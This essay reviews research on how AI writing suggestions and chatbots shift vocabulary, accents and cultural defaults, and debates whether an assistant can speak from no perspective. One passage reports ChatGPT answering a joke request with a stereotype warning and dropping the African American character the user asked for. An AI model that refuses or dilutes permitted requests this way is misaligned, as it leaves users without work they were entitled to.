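Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in their country since birth. Each participant wrote three texts in English, about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email in English asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Each of the four had to be at least 50 words long. The study randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to see GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed, which they could accept with the Tab key. The others wrote unaided.

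The instructions to GPT-4o didn't mention any country. The first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

| Writers | Seconds per text, unaided | Seconds per text, with suggestions | Share of the final text that came from suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 278 | 180 | 53% |
| American | 232 | 161 | 42% |

Indians saved about 35% of their time and Americans just over 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. These times don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that Americans gained more efficiency. That claim depends on dividing writing speed by the number of accepted suggestions, which favours the Americans because they accepted fewer. Agarwal and colleagues partly allow for this by leaving out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions.

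They also suggest that Indians had to correct the suggestions more often, in 63.5% of texts compared with 59.4%. But their significance test treats 100 random resamplings of the same texts as new data. The resamplings varied enough that the gap could easily be chance.

There is better evidence that the writing itself changed. The researchers turned each text into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then measured the cosine similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic. The similarity averaged 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also grew more alike within each country, as one would expect if everyone gets suggestions from the same model.

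The researchers compared each country's assisted texts with the other's unaided ones to find out which group's writing had shifted. Suggestions moved Indian texts toward unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved American texts toward unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). Both shifts are small, and the paper's significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat thousands of pairs of texts from 118 people as independent.

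A simple classifier correctly identified a text's country of origin 90.6% of the time when the text was written without suggestions and 83.5% of the time when it was written with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always answering "Indian" would have scored 55%. The emails are the most interesting case because a request for leave needn't mention any food or festival.

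Agarwal and colleagues also found less cultural detail in the assisted texts. One Indian who wrote unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, while one who had suggestions called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An unaided writer described making biryani in the Malabar style and eating it with lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices".

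These examples are less one-sided than the paper implies. The assisted Diwali text uses the Indian word "diyas" where the unaided one has "earthen lamps", and the unaided biryani writer called nutmeg "exotic". Different people wrote the texts, so we can't know what the assisted writers would have written without help. The counts are also too small to support a firm conclusion. Three of the 36 assisted Indians chose sushi and none of the 24 unaided ones did, while Christmas was about equally popular in both groups.

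A chat assistant that writes whole passages may have a larger effect than autocomplete. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people's texts resembled the AI's most when it gave them a complete answer instead of an outline. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when models edit finished texts, they also change the meaning and use more emotional and argumentative language.

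Agarwal and colleagues did not have participants write again later without the suggestions, so the experiment shows how the suggestions changed their texts but not whether they learned anything from them.

### AI's favourite words in print

Researchers who look for longer-lasting effects mostly count words. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found "intricate" in 1.6% of journal articles in 2022, 13.5% in 2024 and 10.7% in 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the change affected only selected words, and that it was strongest in computer science and almost absent in mathematics.

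In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Words with similar meanings were among those the model used disproportionately often in 24 of the 34 languages, perhaps because word choices learned mainly in English carry over to the others.

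Juzek then tracked each language's 20 most overused words in later news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. The results ranged from an 89% rise in Romanian to a 33% fall in Persian. The mix of news sites in the collection changed over the years, and Juzek couldn't correct for that.

The English result may reflect the model's default to American spelling as well as its word choice. Four of the ten most overused English words end in "-ize", including "revitalize" and "personalize", and most British newspapers would write "-ise".

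Counts of written words also can't show whether a journalist has picked up "emphasize" or pasted it from AI output. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) estimates that the wording of at least 33% of abstracts in 2026 departs from the trend before language models, but acknowledges that this is a minimum for AI use only if AI caused the departure. It considers direct use the likelier explanation, partly because the wording changed faster than a new style usually spreads from person to person.

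It's also unclear whether writing is becoming less varied overall. A University of Southern California study described in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) found a sharp drop in stylistic diversity after ChatGPT's release, whereas *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) found no loss of lexical diversity in science. Both findings could be right. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, suggestions made the vocabulary of each Indian text more varied, up to the American level, but also made the texts more alike. This can happen if, for example, everyone replaces "good" with words from the same longer list.

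### The same words in unscripted speech

Speech helps show whether people have picked up a model's vocabulary, because they can't paste its text into a live conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words of conversational science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Twenty words that language models overuse became about 16% more common on average, while 87 of their synonyms became only about 2% more common. The study included synonyms to account for changes of topic, since people discussing research more often would use both "delve" and "examine" more.

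Most of the changes in individual words could be due to chance, but "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. The Lex Fridman podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the sample before 2022 and 31% afterwards, so one host and his guests could account for part of the rise. Anderson and colleagues do not settle on a cause, because many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT was released.

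Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, control for existing trends more thoroughly. Their revised study covers podcast episodes up to April 2026, using software to select 824,634 that were spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

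As an invented example, suppose that the frequency of "delve" had closely tracked 60% of word A's frequency plus 40% of word B's. If A later appears in 10% of episodes and B in 15%, we would expect "delve" in 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12% of episodes. If it actually appeared in 18%, that would be 50% above expectation. The researchers left close synonyms out of the control because ChatGPT might have affected those too.

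The table shows how far the actual use of "delve" was above or below expectation.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and some, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have remained so. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared on various earlier dates, so an existing trend is an unlikely explanation.

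In the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, use of "delve" rose 44%, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. That change would be hard to notice because the word is still so rare. At 150 words a minute, it amounts to one extra "delve" in about 80 hours of talk.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 native English speakers. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two ordinary words for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The researchers assigned the words at random, so participants' earlier habits can't explain the difference. Only 15 participants noticed the chatbot's pattern.

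In the experiment, people picked up words from a chatbot in only three minutes, and the effect was about as large as in studies of people talking to each other. The podcasts cover years, but it's impossible to tell from them which speakers had used ChatGPT.

Neither result is about culture, because "mug" and "meticulous" don't belong to any one country. A chatbot that said "apartment" to people who normally say "flat" would better test whether the American default spreads.

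### Could a synthetic voice change an accent?

Székely and colleagues argue that spoken assistants could affect accent and speaking style as well as vocabulary. They start from accommodation, the tendency of people in conversation to become more alike in speed, pitch, pronunciation and other features of speech. Someone who accommodates to the same synthetic voice every day might keep some of the changes, and a community that shares the voice might change in the same way. The prestige of AI could strengthen the effect, as prestige does between people.

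Short-term convergence is well established for human speakers. Pardo (2013), in *Measuring phonetic convergence in speech production*, reviews experiments that found it both in conversation and when people only listened, although the findings are inconsistent. *Neural correlates of phonetic convergence and speech imitation* calls the phenomenon "quite subtle". *Speakers are more cooperative and less individual* explains that speakers can also keep their own style or move away from the other person's.

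Lasting change is harder to demonstrate, even between people. *Phonetic accommodation and inhibition in a dynamic neural field model* (2025) describes accumulated short-term accommodation as a key driver of accent change. But *PyPhonPlan* (2026) notes only limited evidence that people keep a voice's features after they stop repeating its words.

Székely and colleagues' best media example comes from Glasgow, where researchers linked the use of London pronunciations, such as "fink" for "think", to viewers' psychological engagement with characters in the soap opera *EastEnders*. An assistant might be more influential than television because it responds to its users, but people may not care about it as they do about a character they have followed for years.

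The evidence that people adjust their speech to match a machine's is mixed and covers only short-term changes. In *Phonetic Accommodation of Human Interlocutors*, participants speaking German shifted details of their pronunciation toward those of both natural and synthetic voices. But in *Speaker Accommodations towards VUI Voices*, 27 participants didn't match the consonant timing of two synthetic voices, and their pitch moved away from that of the voices.

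People may also keep a separate way of talking for machines. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* found that both age groups spoke in longer, higher-pitched utterances to a smart speaker than to a person. If so, they might never carry habits from that style into a conversation with a friend.

Székely and colleagues acknowledge that most studies don't test whether people's ordinary speech changes after the interaction ends. Their warning that companies or political movements could use synthetic voices to shape how people talk is therefore conjecture. To test it, researchers could randomly assign people an American or British assistant voice and record them talking to friends before they start using it and several months later.

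### Help, prestige and refusal

Moving towards a shared standard can be useful, particularly for people who write English as a second language. A researcher in Seoul may find it easier to get read if they write the English that journals expect, and a job applicant in Pune may not want an application to sound Indian. Juzek cites earlier research in which authors at universities in non-English-speaking countries took up the words that AI uses unusually often more than others did, which suggests that many were using AI for help with the language.

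No one seems to have studied whether this help gets second-language writers more readers or jobs. The help could also backfire. Yakura and colleagues warn that people may come to associate words like "delve" with low skill or careless use of AI, and Juzek writes that existing AI detectors are biased against non-native writers.

Adapting to a prestige variety is nothing new either. Indian schools taught British spelling long before chatbots existed. Yakura and colleagues reply that a few AI systems now talk to a vast number of people, and that such a hub can influence even people who never use it. Their simulation shows that this could happen, but not that it has. School systems and national broadcasters are also hubs, though few have had users in so many countries.

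Users can also refuse suggestions. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw, and none of the Indian participants wrote about the first celebrity the model proposed. The model also switched to Indian suggestions once the text included some Indian context. But about 69% of the rejected suggestions disappeared within half a second because the writer kept typing, so most rejections probably weren't deliberate. The few suggestions that Indian participants accepted still supplied more than half of their text.

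The decline of "delve" looks like resistance on a larger scale, since speakers began to avoid the word around the time it became known as a sign of ChatGPT. OpenAI also made its later models use it less, which may explain part of the decline. Less notorious words, such as "showcase", are still used more than they were before ChatGPT.

Better tools might make it easier for writers to refuse an AI's suggestions. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, a live display of how closely a text matched the AI's suggestion helped people decide how much to reuse. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that writers felt more ownership of a text when the suggestions imitated their own style, though they also accepted more of them. Such suggestions could still carry the AI's cultural defaults, for example by proposing Christmas to an Indian writer.

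Agarwal and colleagues call their findings concrete evidence of "AI colonialism". That is a lot to conclude from about 12 minutes of writing per person, especially as the classifier could still tell where most of the texts came from. Studies of lasting changes in how people write or speak have measured small effects, and the change in the use of "delve" reversed within about two years. But an Indian user who writes every work email with suggestions on will keep sending emails that sound less Indian, whether or not their own English changes.

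## Can a voice have no perspective?

A voice with no perspective would solve much of the problem, because no reader would have to adjust to it and it couldn't pull anyone's writing towards one country's style. Philosophers have long treated a view from nowhere as something to aim for, and AI developers describe objectivity in similar terms. A newer proposal is that a language model might have a view from everywhere, since it has learned from many kinds of people. Critics of both ideas reply that every view reflects a particular standpoint.

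### Nowhere

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the phrase famous with his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. For Nagel, people become more objective by stepping back. They notice that how things look depends partly on where they stand, and they form a wider picture that includes their own position and explains why things look that way from it. Astronomy, for example, describes how the planets move and also explains why the sun seems to cross the sky. People can step back repeatedly, and a view from nowhere would be the end of this process, where nothing in the picture depends on being a particular person or even a human being.

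Nagel didn't think anyone could reach that point and stay there. He held that objectivity comes in degrees, and that becoming more objective leaves out some things, such as what an experience is like for the person having it.

When Rodney Jones asked the ChatGPT and Claude of early 2024 whether they had a culture, both denied it in such similar terms that Jones wondered whether they belonged to the same "(non)culture". Jones grants that a being without a culture might well sound this bland. But the chatbots treated culture as a matter of identity, experiences and emotions, which a program can easily disclaim. They also wrote a particular standard English, assumed that communication should be clear, and named harmlessness and honesty as values, so by those measures they did have a culture. Jones adds that if people accept such a default as "culture-less", it becomes the norm from which everyone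 else's way of talking departs.

A chatbot's description of itself is poor evidence of what its makers believe, and their published documents make more modest claims. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says it wants people of all political views to have good reason to find Claude "fair and trustworthy", and wants Claude to be even-handed and lean towards balanced information on political questions. These aims concern how Claude treats people who disagree with one another. The passage also uses the stronger word "unbiased", but being unbiased in approach is not the same as having no cultural origin. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic expects Claude to use human concepts by default because it learned from human text.

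Anthropic's 2025 study *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* tests fairness in the same sense. It pairs requests from opposite sides of an issue and compares how well the model serves each side. Because the study concentrates on American politics, a model could score perfectly while treating American disagreements as the ones that matter.

OpenAI's wording is closer to Nagel's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses they would like to hear it.

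The same document is open about its values, however, including human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves. Someone who thinks parents should have the last word on a marriage will not find that neutral. OpenAI does not want the model to impose its views. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. A model could scrupulously avoid imposing its views and still have a standpoint.

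It isn't always obvious which instructions express values. OpenAI retired most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style, and the instructions to love humanity and to be curious no longer have their own sections. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style. Whoever is right, someone had to decide whether these instructions concerned style or values.

In these documents, both companies promise fairness between users, and OpenAI also promises an objective approach, but neither claims that its model has no perspective. The claim to have no culture came from the chatbots' own answers.

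### Everywhere

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) starts from a thought experiment by the political philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or religion. They couldn't favour themselves, so the rules they agreed on would be fair. One difficulty is that real people can't forget who they are, so someone who has always been rich still brings that experience to reasoning behind the veil.

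Rawls sought impartiality by asking people to reason as if they did not know their own identities. A language model has no class, race or childhood to set aside, but it has learned from an enormous number of texts by and about people who have them. Neuman suggests that a model might approach impartiality by drawing on many standpoints without occupying any of them.

Neuman offers this as a hypothesis and warns that having no human identity doesn't free a model from cultural location. Wealthy, literate people produce more text than others, and marginalised groups often appear in descriptions by outsiders. If a model's moral judgments nevertheless sound impartial, Neuman sees four possible sources:

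- **Rawlsian abstraction:** the model really does ignore who benefits, protects basic liberties and gives weight to the worst off.
- **Corpus averaging:** it produces a statistical compromise between the positions in its training text.
- **Dominant discourse:** it reproduces the norms of educated, English-speaking institutions such as universities, courts and newspapers.
- **Alignment-induced universalism:** post-training has rewarded the language of safety, fairness and inclusion.

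Any of these could lead a model to recommend more help for the poor, and in much the same words. Neuman therefore proposes testing the model's choices. Researchers would give a model the same dilemma with no assigned identity, then as a rich person, a poor person, an employer or a worker, and then without telling it which position it will occupy. A Rawlsian model's decision shouldn't depend on its assigned identity. Researchers could also invent groups, which Neuman calls the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model can't rely on what people usually write about familiar ones. If renaming the Taves "Black" or "Christian" changes the model's decision, it is reacting to the label. Another test would make a historically dominant group the poorest one and check whether the model helps it.

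Neuman would look for the source of any impartiality by comparing models before and after each stage of training and by giving the same dilemmas to people from different backgrounds. The paper's abstract mentions data comparing humans, base models and fine-tuned models, but the draft contains none. Models tend to give secular, individualist answers to value surveys, which fits "dominant discourse" better than an even mixture of the world's views, though those surveys didn't include dilemmas like Neuman's.

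Even a model that passed the tests would need a rule for combining everyone's interests. Suppose 80% of a society are Orins, 10% are Belans and 10% are Taves, and three policies would give them these levels of welfare (all figures are invented):

| Policy | Orins | Belans | Taves | Average per person | Average per group | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 2 |
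| B | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

Someone who wants the highest expected welfare picks policy A if they have an equal chance of being any person in the society, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.4. They pick B if they have an equal chance of belonging to each group. Someone who follows Rawls and looks after the worst off picks C. Neuman knows that ignorance of one's identity doesn't settle which policy to choose, and credits the economist John Harsanyi with showing that it can lead to utilitarianism, the view that total welfare is what counts.

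None of these three choosers is selfish, but they still disagree. An assistant that tried to combine the world's views on marriage would face the same choice, because it could count people, countries or traditions. Neuman accepts that there is no neutral way to set the weights.

The usual ways of combining opinions also lose some of them. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) that a majority vote can eliminate a minority's view, while an average weakens it. If seven of ten raters prefer wedding advice that leaves every decision to the couple, and the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, the data will show no disagreement.

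A simpler problem with the view from everywhere is that any default answer is a single text with a particular set of assumptions. A model may be able to write as a Saudi grandmother or a Danish student, but the amount of text it was trained on doesn't tell us which assumptions its answers will contain when nobody specifies a perspective.

It may not represent those other standpoints very well either. Jones asked ChatGPT to describe New York's birds in the voice of an African American birdwatcher. The reply began "Yo, check it out!" and compared the peregrine falcon to Jay-Z. To Jones it sounded like a white man, probably not a birdwatcher, doing an impression. Neuman calls this "lexical mimicry", in which a model reproduces a group's recognisable words without the priorities and internal disagreements behind the group's judgments.

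When Jones then asked for a joke featuring an African American birdwatcher, ChatGPT warned about stereotypes and told a joke about a bird with a pencil. Leaving out race made the joke safer, but it also left out the African American character Jones had asked for. Jones mentions Christian Cooper, a Black birdwatcher whom a white woman threatened with the police in Central Park, as a reminder that race can matter a great deal in birdwatching.

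### Somewhere

In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's output reflects a particular perspective. They draw on feminist philosophers of science, particularly Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding.

In a 1988 essay, Haraway called the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick" and rejected the claim to be everywhere equally as another way of avoiding responsibility for a position. Haraway argued that people get a wider view by starting from a particular place, admitting it and connecting what they see with what others see from elsewhere. Haraway called this situated knowledge, and it does not imply that all views are equally good.

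What Harding calls strong objectivity requires researchers to examine the background beliefs they all share, as well as their results. With weak objectivity, they check only the results. If an American company asks American reviewers to check wedding advice for cultural assumptions, they may all fail to notice that a reference to the county clerk assumes an American setting. Adding more American reviewers wouldn't help, because someone has to ask why the answer seemed ordinary to them.

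Nagel, Haraway and Harding all wanted people to include their own position in their picture of the world. Nagel hoped that the picture would depend less on that position with each step back. Haraway and Harding doubted that anyone leaves their position behind, and thought that people on the margins of a society often notice things that those at its centre miss.

Murray-Rust and colleagues mainly criticize the word "bias". A bias is a departure from some standard. When software screens job applicants, the law sets a standard, and an auditor can check whether changing an applicant's sex changes the decision. A conversation about weddings has no such decision to check and no agreed correct answer. Calling the assistant's answer biased therefore leaves out what it is biased relative to, and suggests that an unbiased answer exists. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a review of 189 papers on bias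 in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the term.

They illustrate the point with websites that require real names. Asking whether such a policy is biased leaves out the questions of who decides what counts as a real name and whether the site needs the rule at all. A site with the rule has taken a position on both questions, even if it applies the rule to everyone equally.

Murray-Rust and colleagues are right that people often use "bias" without naming a standard, but the word is still sometimes the right one. One can call a room too hot without believing in a perfect temperature. Some ordinary questions to assistants also have a standard. If someone in Madrid asks for the emergency number and gets 911, the answer is wrong, and a tendency to make that mistake is a bias towards countries that use 911. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that researchers can measure bias in limited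 situations. Their case is much stronger for manners and values, where people disagree about the standard itself.

Their alternative is to describe a model's position as building up in layers: the text people have written, the developer's selection from it, fine-tuning, the system prompt, the application and the live conversation. At each layer they separate the people who did the work, what they intended, and what the system does. For example, the makers of C4's blocklist meant to remove harmful pages, but it also removed text in African American English. Sometimes an earlier layer shows through a later one, as when a model's usual opinions persist under a persona that a user has assigned.

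A standpoint can also be deliberate. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention Te Hiku Media's Māori language models, which are trained on text that the Māori community governs. Nobody would call their Māori standpoint a fault.

They describe the vendors' answer as "nowhere", the claim that models are even-handed instruments with no positions of their own. This description overstates what Anthropic and OpenAI have published, since both documents set out values at length. It better fits the chatbots' denials and the common assumption that what remains is neutral once a developer has removed the known biases.

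A harder problem for Murray-Rust and colleagues' account is whether a model's position is stable enough to count as one. They cite a study in which framing explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. If a person's politics changed that much with the wording of a question, we'd say they had no settled politics. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply in effect that the lower layers change slowly while the conversation changes fast. That seems plausible for spelling or assumptions about who pays for a wedding, but less convincing for political opinions.

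Murray-Rust and colleagues raise two objections of their own, one of which is ethical. Black women and other marginalised people developed these ideas to explain why others didn't believe them, and it might be wrong to borrow the ideas for a company's product. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that they are applying the ideas to the opposite problem, that people believe language models more than they should, partly because the models sound neutral. This is a good defence of using the concept to criticise a product, but it would not excuse a company that used the concept to make its product look thoughtful, which is a risk with published positionality statements.

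The other objection is that a model has no life. It has never been poor or foreign, and nobody can hold it to account for what it writes. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept this. They argue that people treat a model's output as if someone were speaking, so asking where the speech comes from is still useful, whatever a model really is. But a concept can be useful for only part of a job, so we should check which part this one helps with.

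### Does every utterance have a position?

Murray-Rust and colleagues adopt the cultural theorist Stuart Hall's principle that there is "no enunciation without positionality". Hall was writing about people, who have histories. Whether the principle also applies to a machine depends on what counts as a position.

In the modest sense, a position is just a cultural standpoint, and text can have one without a person having written it. Machine text has one because any text must use some variety of a language and must explain some things but not others, while readers differ in what they already know. "The constitution" refers to one document only if writer and reader have the same country in mind. Even a computer-generated railway timetable uses a particular language and the local time.

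But a position in this sense can make almost no difference to the reader. "Seven times eight is fifty-six" is in English, and its number words have a history, yet a reader in Pune can use it without adjusting anything. The wedding answer depends on its assumptions far more than the multiplication does. So even if every utterance has a position, we learn little from that about how much the position matters.

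Standpoint theory uses a more demanding sense of "standpoint", in which someone's place in society shapes what they can know and makes them answerable for what they say. Facts about language don't establish that a voice has a standpoint in this sense, and a model doesn't have one. Even people don't get one automatically, as Fazelpour and Fleisher distinguish belonging to a marginalised group from having the insight associated with it. A model playing a poor woman neither belongs to such a group nor has that insight.

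It is easy to prove the modest claim about a text and then write as if one had proved the demanding claim about the model. Anyone can check "This answer assumes that the couple pays" against the text. "The model sees the world as an American does" suggests that the model has experiences, which nobody has shown. Someone also has to be responsible for the assumptions in the text. Murray-Rust and colleagues assign responsibility to the whole arrangement of people and systems around the model, which risks leaving nobody in particular to complain to. For a default voice, the obvious candidate is the company, because it can change the default.

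Having a position doesn't make an answer wrong, either. Algebra got its name from the work of a scholar in ninth-century Baghdad, and its results hold everywhere. Where a principle came from doesn't settle how widely people should apply it. *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics*, a commentary on Anthropic's constitution, describes the company as selecting a "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) personality for Claude. According to the commentary, WEIRD cultures have done well with principles often described as universal, but that success doesn't show how widely people should apply them.

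### Neutral between whom?

Even if complete neutrality is impossible, some answers can be more neutral than others. A flat map of the world can show areas or angles accurately, but not both. Similarly, an answer can be fair on one dispute while taking a side on another. For example, it can be neutral between two sides while accepting an assumption that both share and other people reject.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* rejects "objectivity" as too incoherent to be useful and proposes a measurable standard, "maximum equal approval." Under this standard, a model should answer a question on a controversial topic in the way that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their view, provided that the same percentage of each side does so.

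As an invented example, suppose people in one country disagree about whether frail parents should move into a care home or live with their children. Researchers test three answers:

| Answer | Care-home side | Family side | People who find the question shameful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, slightly favours care homes | 95% | 55% | 5% |
| Detailed, balanced | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Vague | 40% | 40% | 40% |

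With only the first two groups, the balanced answer wins because the answer that favours care homes has unequal approval, despite its higher average of 75%. Finding the balanced answer is an achievement, and it doesn't require anyone to speak without a perspective.

If we add the people in the last column, who think a decent person wouldn't even consider a care home, the balanced answer no longer has equal approval, and the vague one wins. The definition doesn't settle whether to include them, because it starts from a list of sides. That list may be fairly obvious in a dispute within one country, but for an assistant with users all over the world, much of the cultural standpoint comes from choosing it. An answer can be neutral between the two sides of an American argument and still seem American to everyone outside it, because it assumes that argument is what the question is about.

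Nagel's method also works better for the descriptive parts of an answer than for advice. "Children should look after their parents" becomes more objective when someone steps back and writes "In some families, children look after their parents, and in others they pay for care." Most people could accept the second sentence, but it's no longer advice. To tell someone what to do, the assistant has to put some considerations ahead of others, and people disagree about which should come first.

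### Advice about an ageing parent

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "My mother is 79 and can't really manage on her own any more. What should I do?" without mentioning a country. The assistant could try to be neutral in several ways, but each involves assumptions.

| Attempt at neutrality | What the answer has to assume |
|---|---|
| List the options: help at home, moving in together, a care home | These options exist and the family can afford them, all are decent enough to mention, and the person asking may choose |
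| Argue both for a care home and for living with family | There are two sides, and they deserve equal space |
| Advise doing whatever the mother wants | Her wishes come before the family's |
| Ask what matters most to the user | The user's priorities should settle the question |
| Combine the world's customs, for example living with a child plus paid help | Some way of weighting the customs, and an idea of which child or in-law does the work |
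| Recommend a doctor or social worker | Such services are within reach, and outsiders have a place in the decision |

Recommending a professional can express an agenda, even though it looks like the safest choice because it hardly commits the assistant to anything. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI called refusing to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda" in an earlier version of the Model Spec. Recommending a social worker is also a form of agenda if the user lives somewhere that has none, or comes from a family that would be ashamed to call one.

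Combining customs may be the worst of the six. It could produce an arrangement that no family has asked for, and if the model has learned that daughters-in-law usually provide the care, it might present that as common sense.

The October 2026 Model Spec doesn't settle the case, because it tells the model both to approach questions objectively and to follow relevant social norms. If everyone the user knows expects children to take a parent in, following those norms could mean starting from that expectation and helping the user manage it. Approaching the question objectively could mean presenting this arrangement as one option among several. Both readings are reasonable.

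Asking a question first does the least harm, because the user can easily correct a wrong assumption, for example by replying "my brothers and I will decide together." Asking "Who is deciding this with you, and what does your mother want?" would assume even less than asking about the user's own priorities, although it still gives the mother a say that some families wouldn't.

Other parts of the answer need almost no adjustment, because nearly anywhere it's worth finding out whether she is eating properly, taking the right medicines or falling. An assistant could begin with those questions and make the rest of its advice conditional, with one paragraph for families who expect her to live with a child and another for a mother who is determined to stay in her own home. Somebody still has to choose which situations to include, but readers can see if theirs is missing, whereas "Sit down with her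 and talk honestly about assisted living" gives them no sign that anyone has made a choice.

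## Should an assistant keep one voice, match its user, or state its position?

If no answer is free of assumptions, a company with users worldwide has to decide whose assumptions its assistant will make. It could give everyone the same voice, match the way each user writes, offer a menu of voices, or publish a statement of the assistant's standpoint. It could also leave some of the work to models that communities build for themselves. These policies can be combined, and the best one for spelling and tone may be wrong for advice about families.

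### One standard voice

The case for a single voice is mostly practical. People in Lagos, Pune and Leeds can all read plain standard English and forward it to a colleague. The company tests only one voice, and nobody gets a caricature based on the software's guess about who they are. Smith and colleagues criticize the standard default but acknowledge the traditional arguments that a shared standard helps people understand one another, run an administration and get an education. They reply that these benefits have never been evenly spread, and that people don't need to converge on one variety if software can translate between them.

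The main drawback of keeping one voice is that the same people always have to adapt. If a model works better in standard English, speakers of other varieties have a reason to switch to it, which Smith and colleagues call "digital code-switching". Such switching causes psychological strain in ordinary life, but they say more research is needed to show whether it also does so with software. A single voice may also lead users to write more like it, as autocomplete did with Indian writers.

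Smith and colleagues argue more broadly that the alternatives do harm too. A model that automatically imitates a minority's way of speaking may stereotype its speakers or take their language without credit. They mention a "Gen Z Translator" for ChatGPT that often produces African American English and labels it youth slang. Good imitation also helps impostors, such as the Russian misinformation bots that have posed as Black people online. Yet if the company blocks imitation altogether, only speakers of standard English can get replies in their own variety of English.

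Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is correct, and that the more basic question is who has the authority to decide. At the moment, a few companies decide. It is fair to object to this, but speakers disagree with one another, so giving them the decision would still leave a choice to make. The dilemma is also easier to resolve if we separate imitation that users ask for from imitation that they didn't ask for. Smith and colleagues say that replying in a dialect may do no harm when its own speakers request it. Using the standard variety unless asked for another would meet many of their objections, though not the one about outsiders who request a dialect that isn't theirs.

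### Testing assistants that match

Matching a user's language variety should spare them the effort of switching to another, and people often warm to someone who talks as they do. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, predicted that people would trust an assistant more, and accept more of its suggestions, if it used their own variety.

In one study, 498 Black Americans who used African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who used queer slang each watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. The assistant made suggestions in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. Participants could click "Use LLM's Response" or "I'll figure it out myself".

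The suggestions contained only a friendly opening and a phrase expressing moderate confidence, with no answer, so participants were judging the manner alone. GPT-4 had written the phrases in advance, and the researchers kept those that at least four out of five checkers recognised as the intended variety.

The table shows which assistant did better on each measure, with the size of the difference (d) in brackets where it was statistically significant.

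| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | Standard English (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Trust | Standard English (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard English (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Less frustration | Standard English (0.21) | Standard English (0.25) |
| Feeling of a social presence | No clear difference | Queer slang (0.23) |
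| Overall preference | Standard English (0.44) | No clear difference |

According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard assistant. For queer slang speakers, though, the difference was small (d = 0.08) and not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

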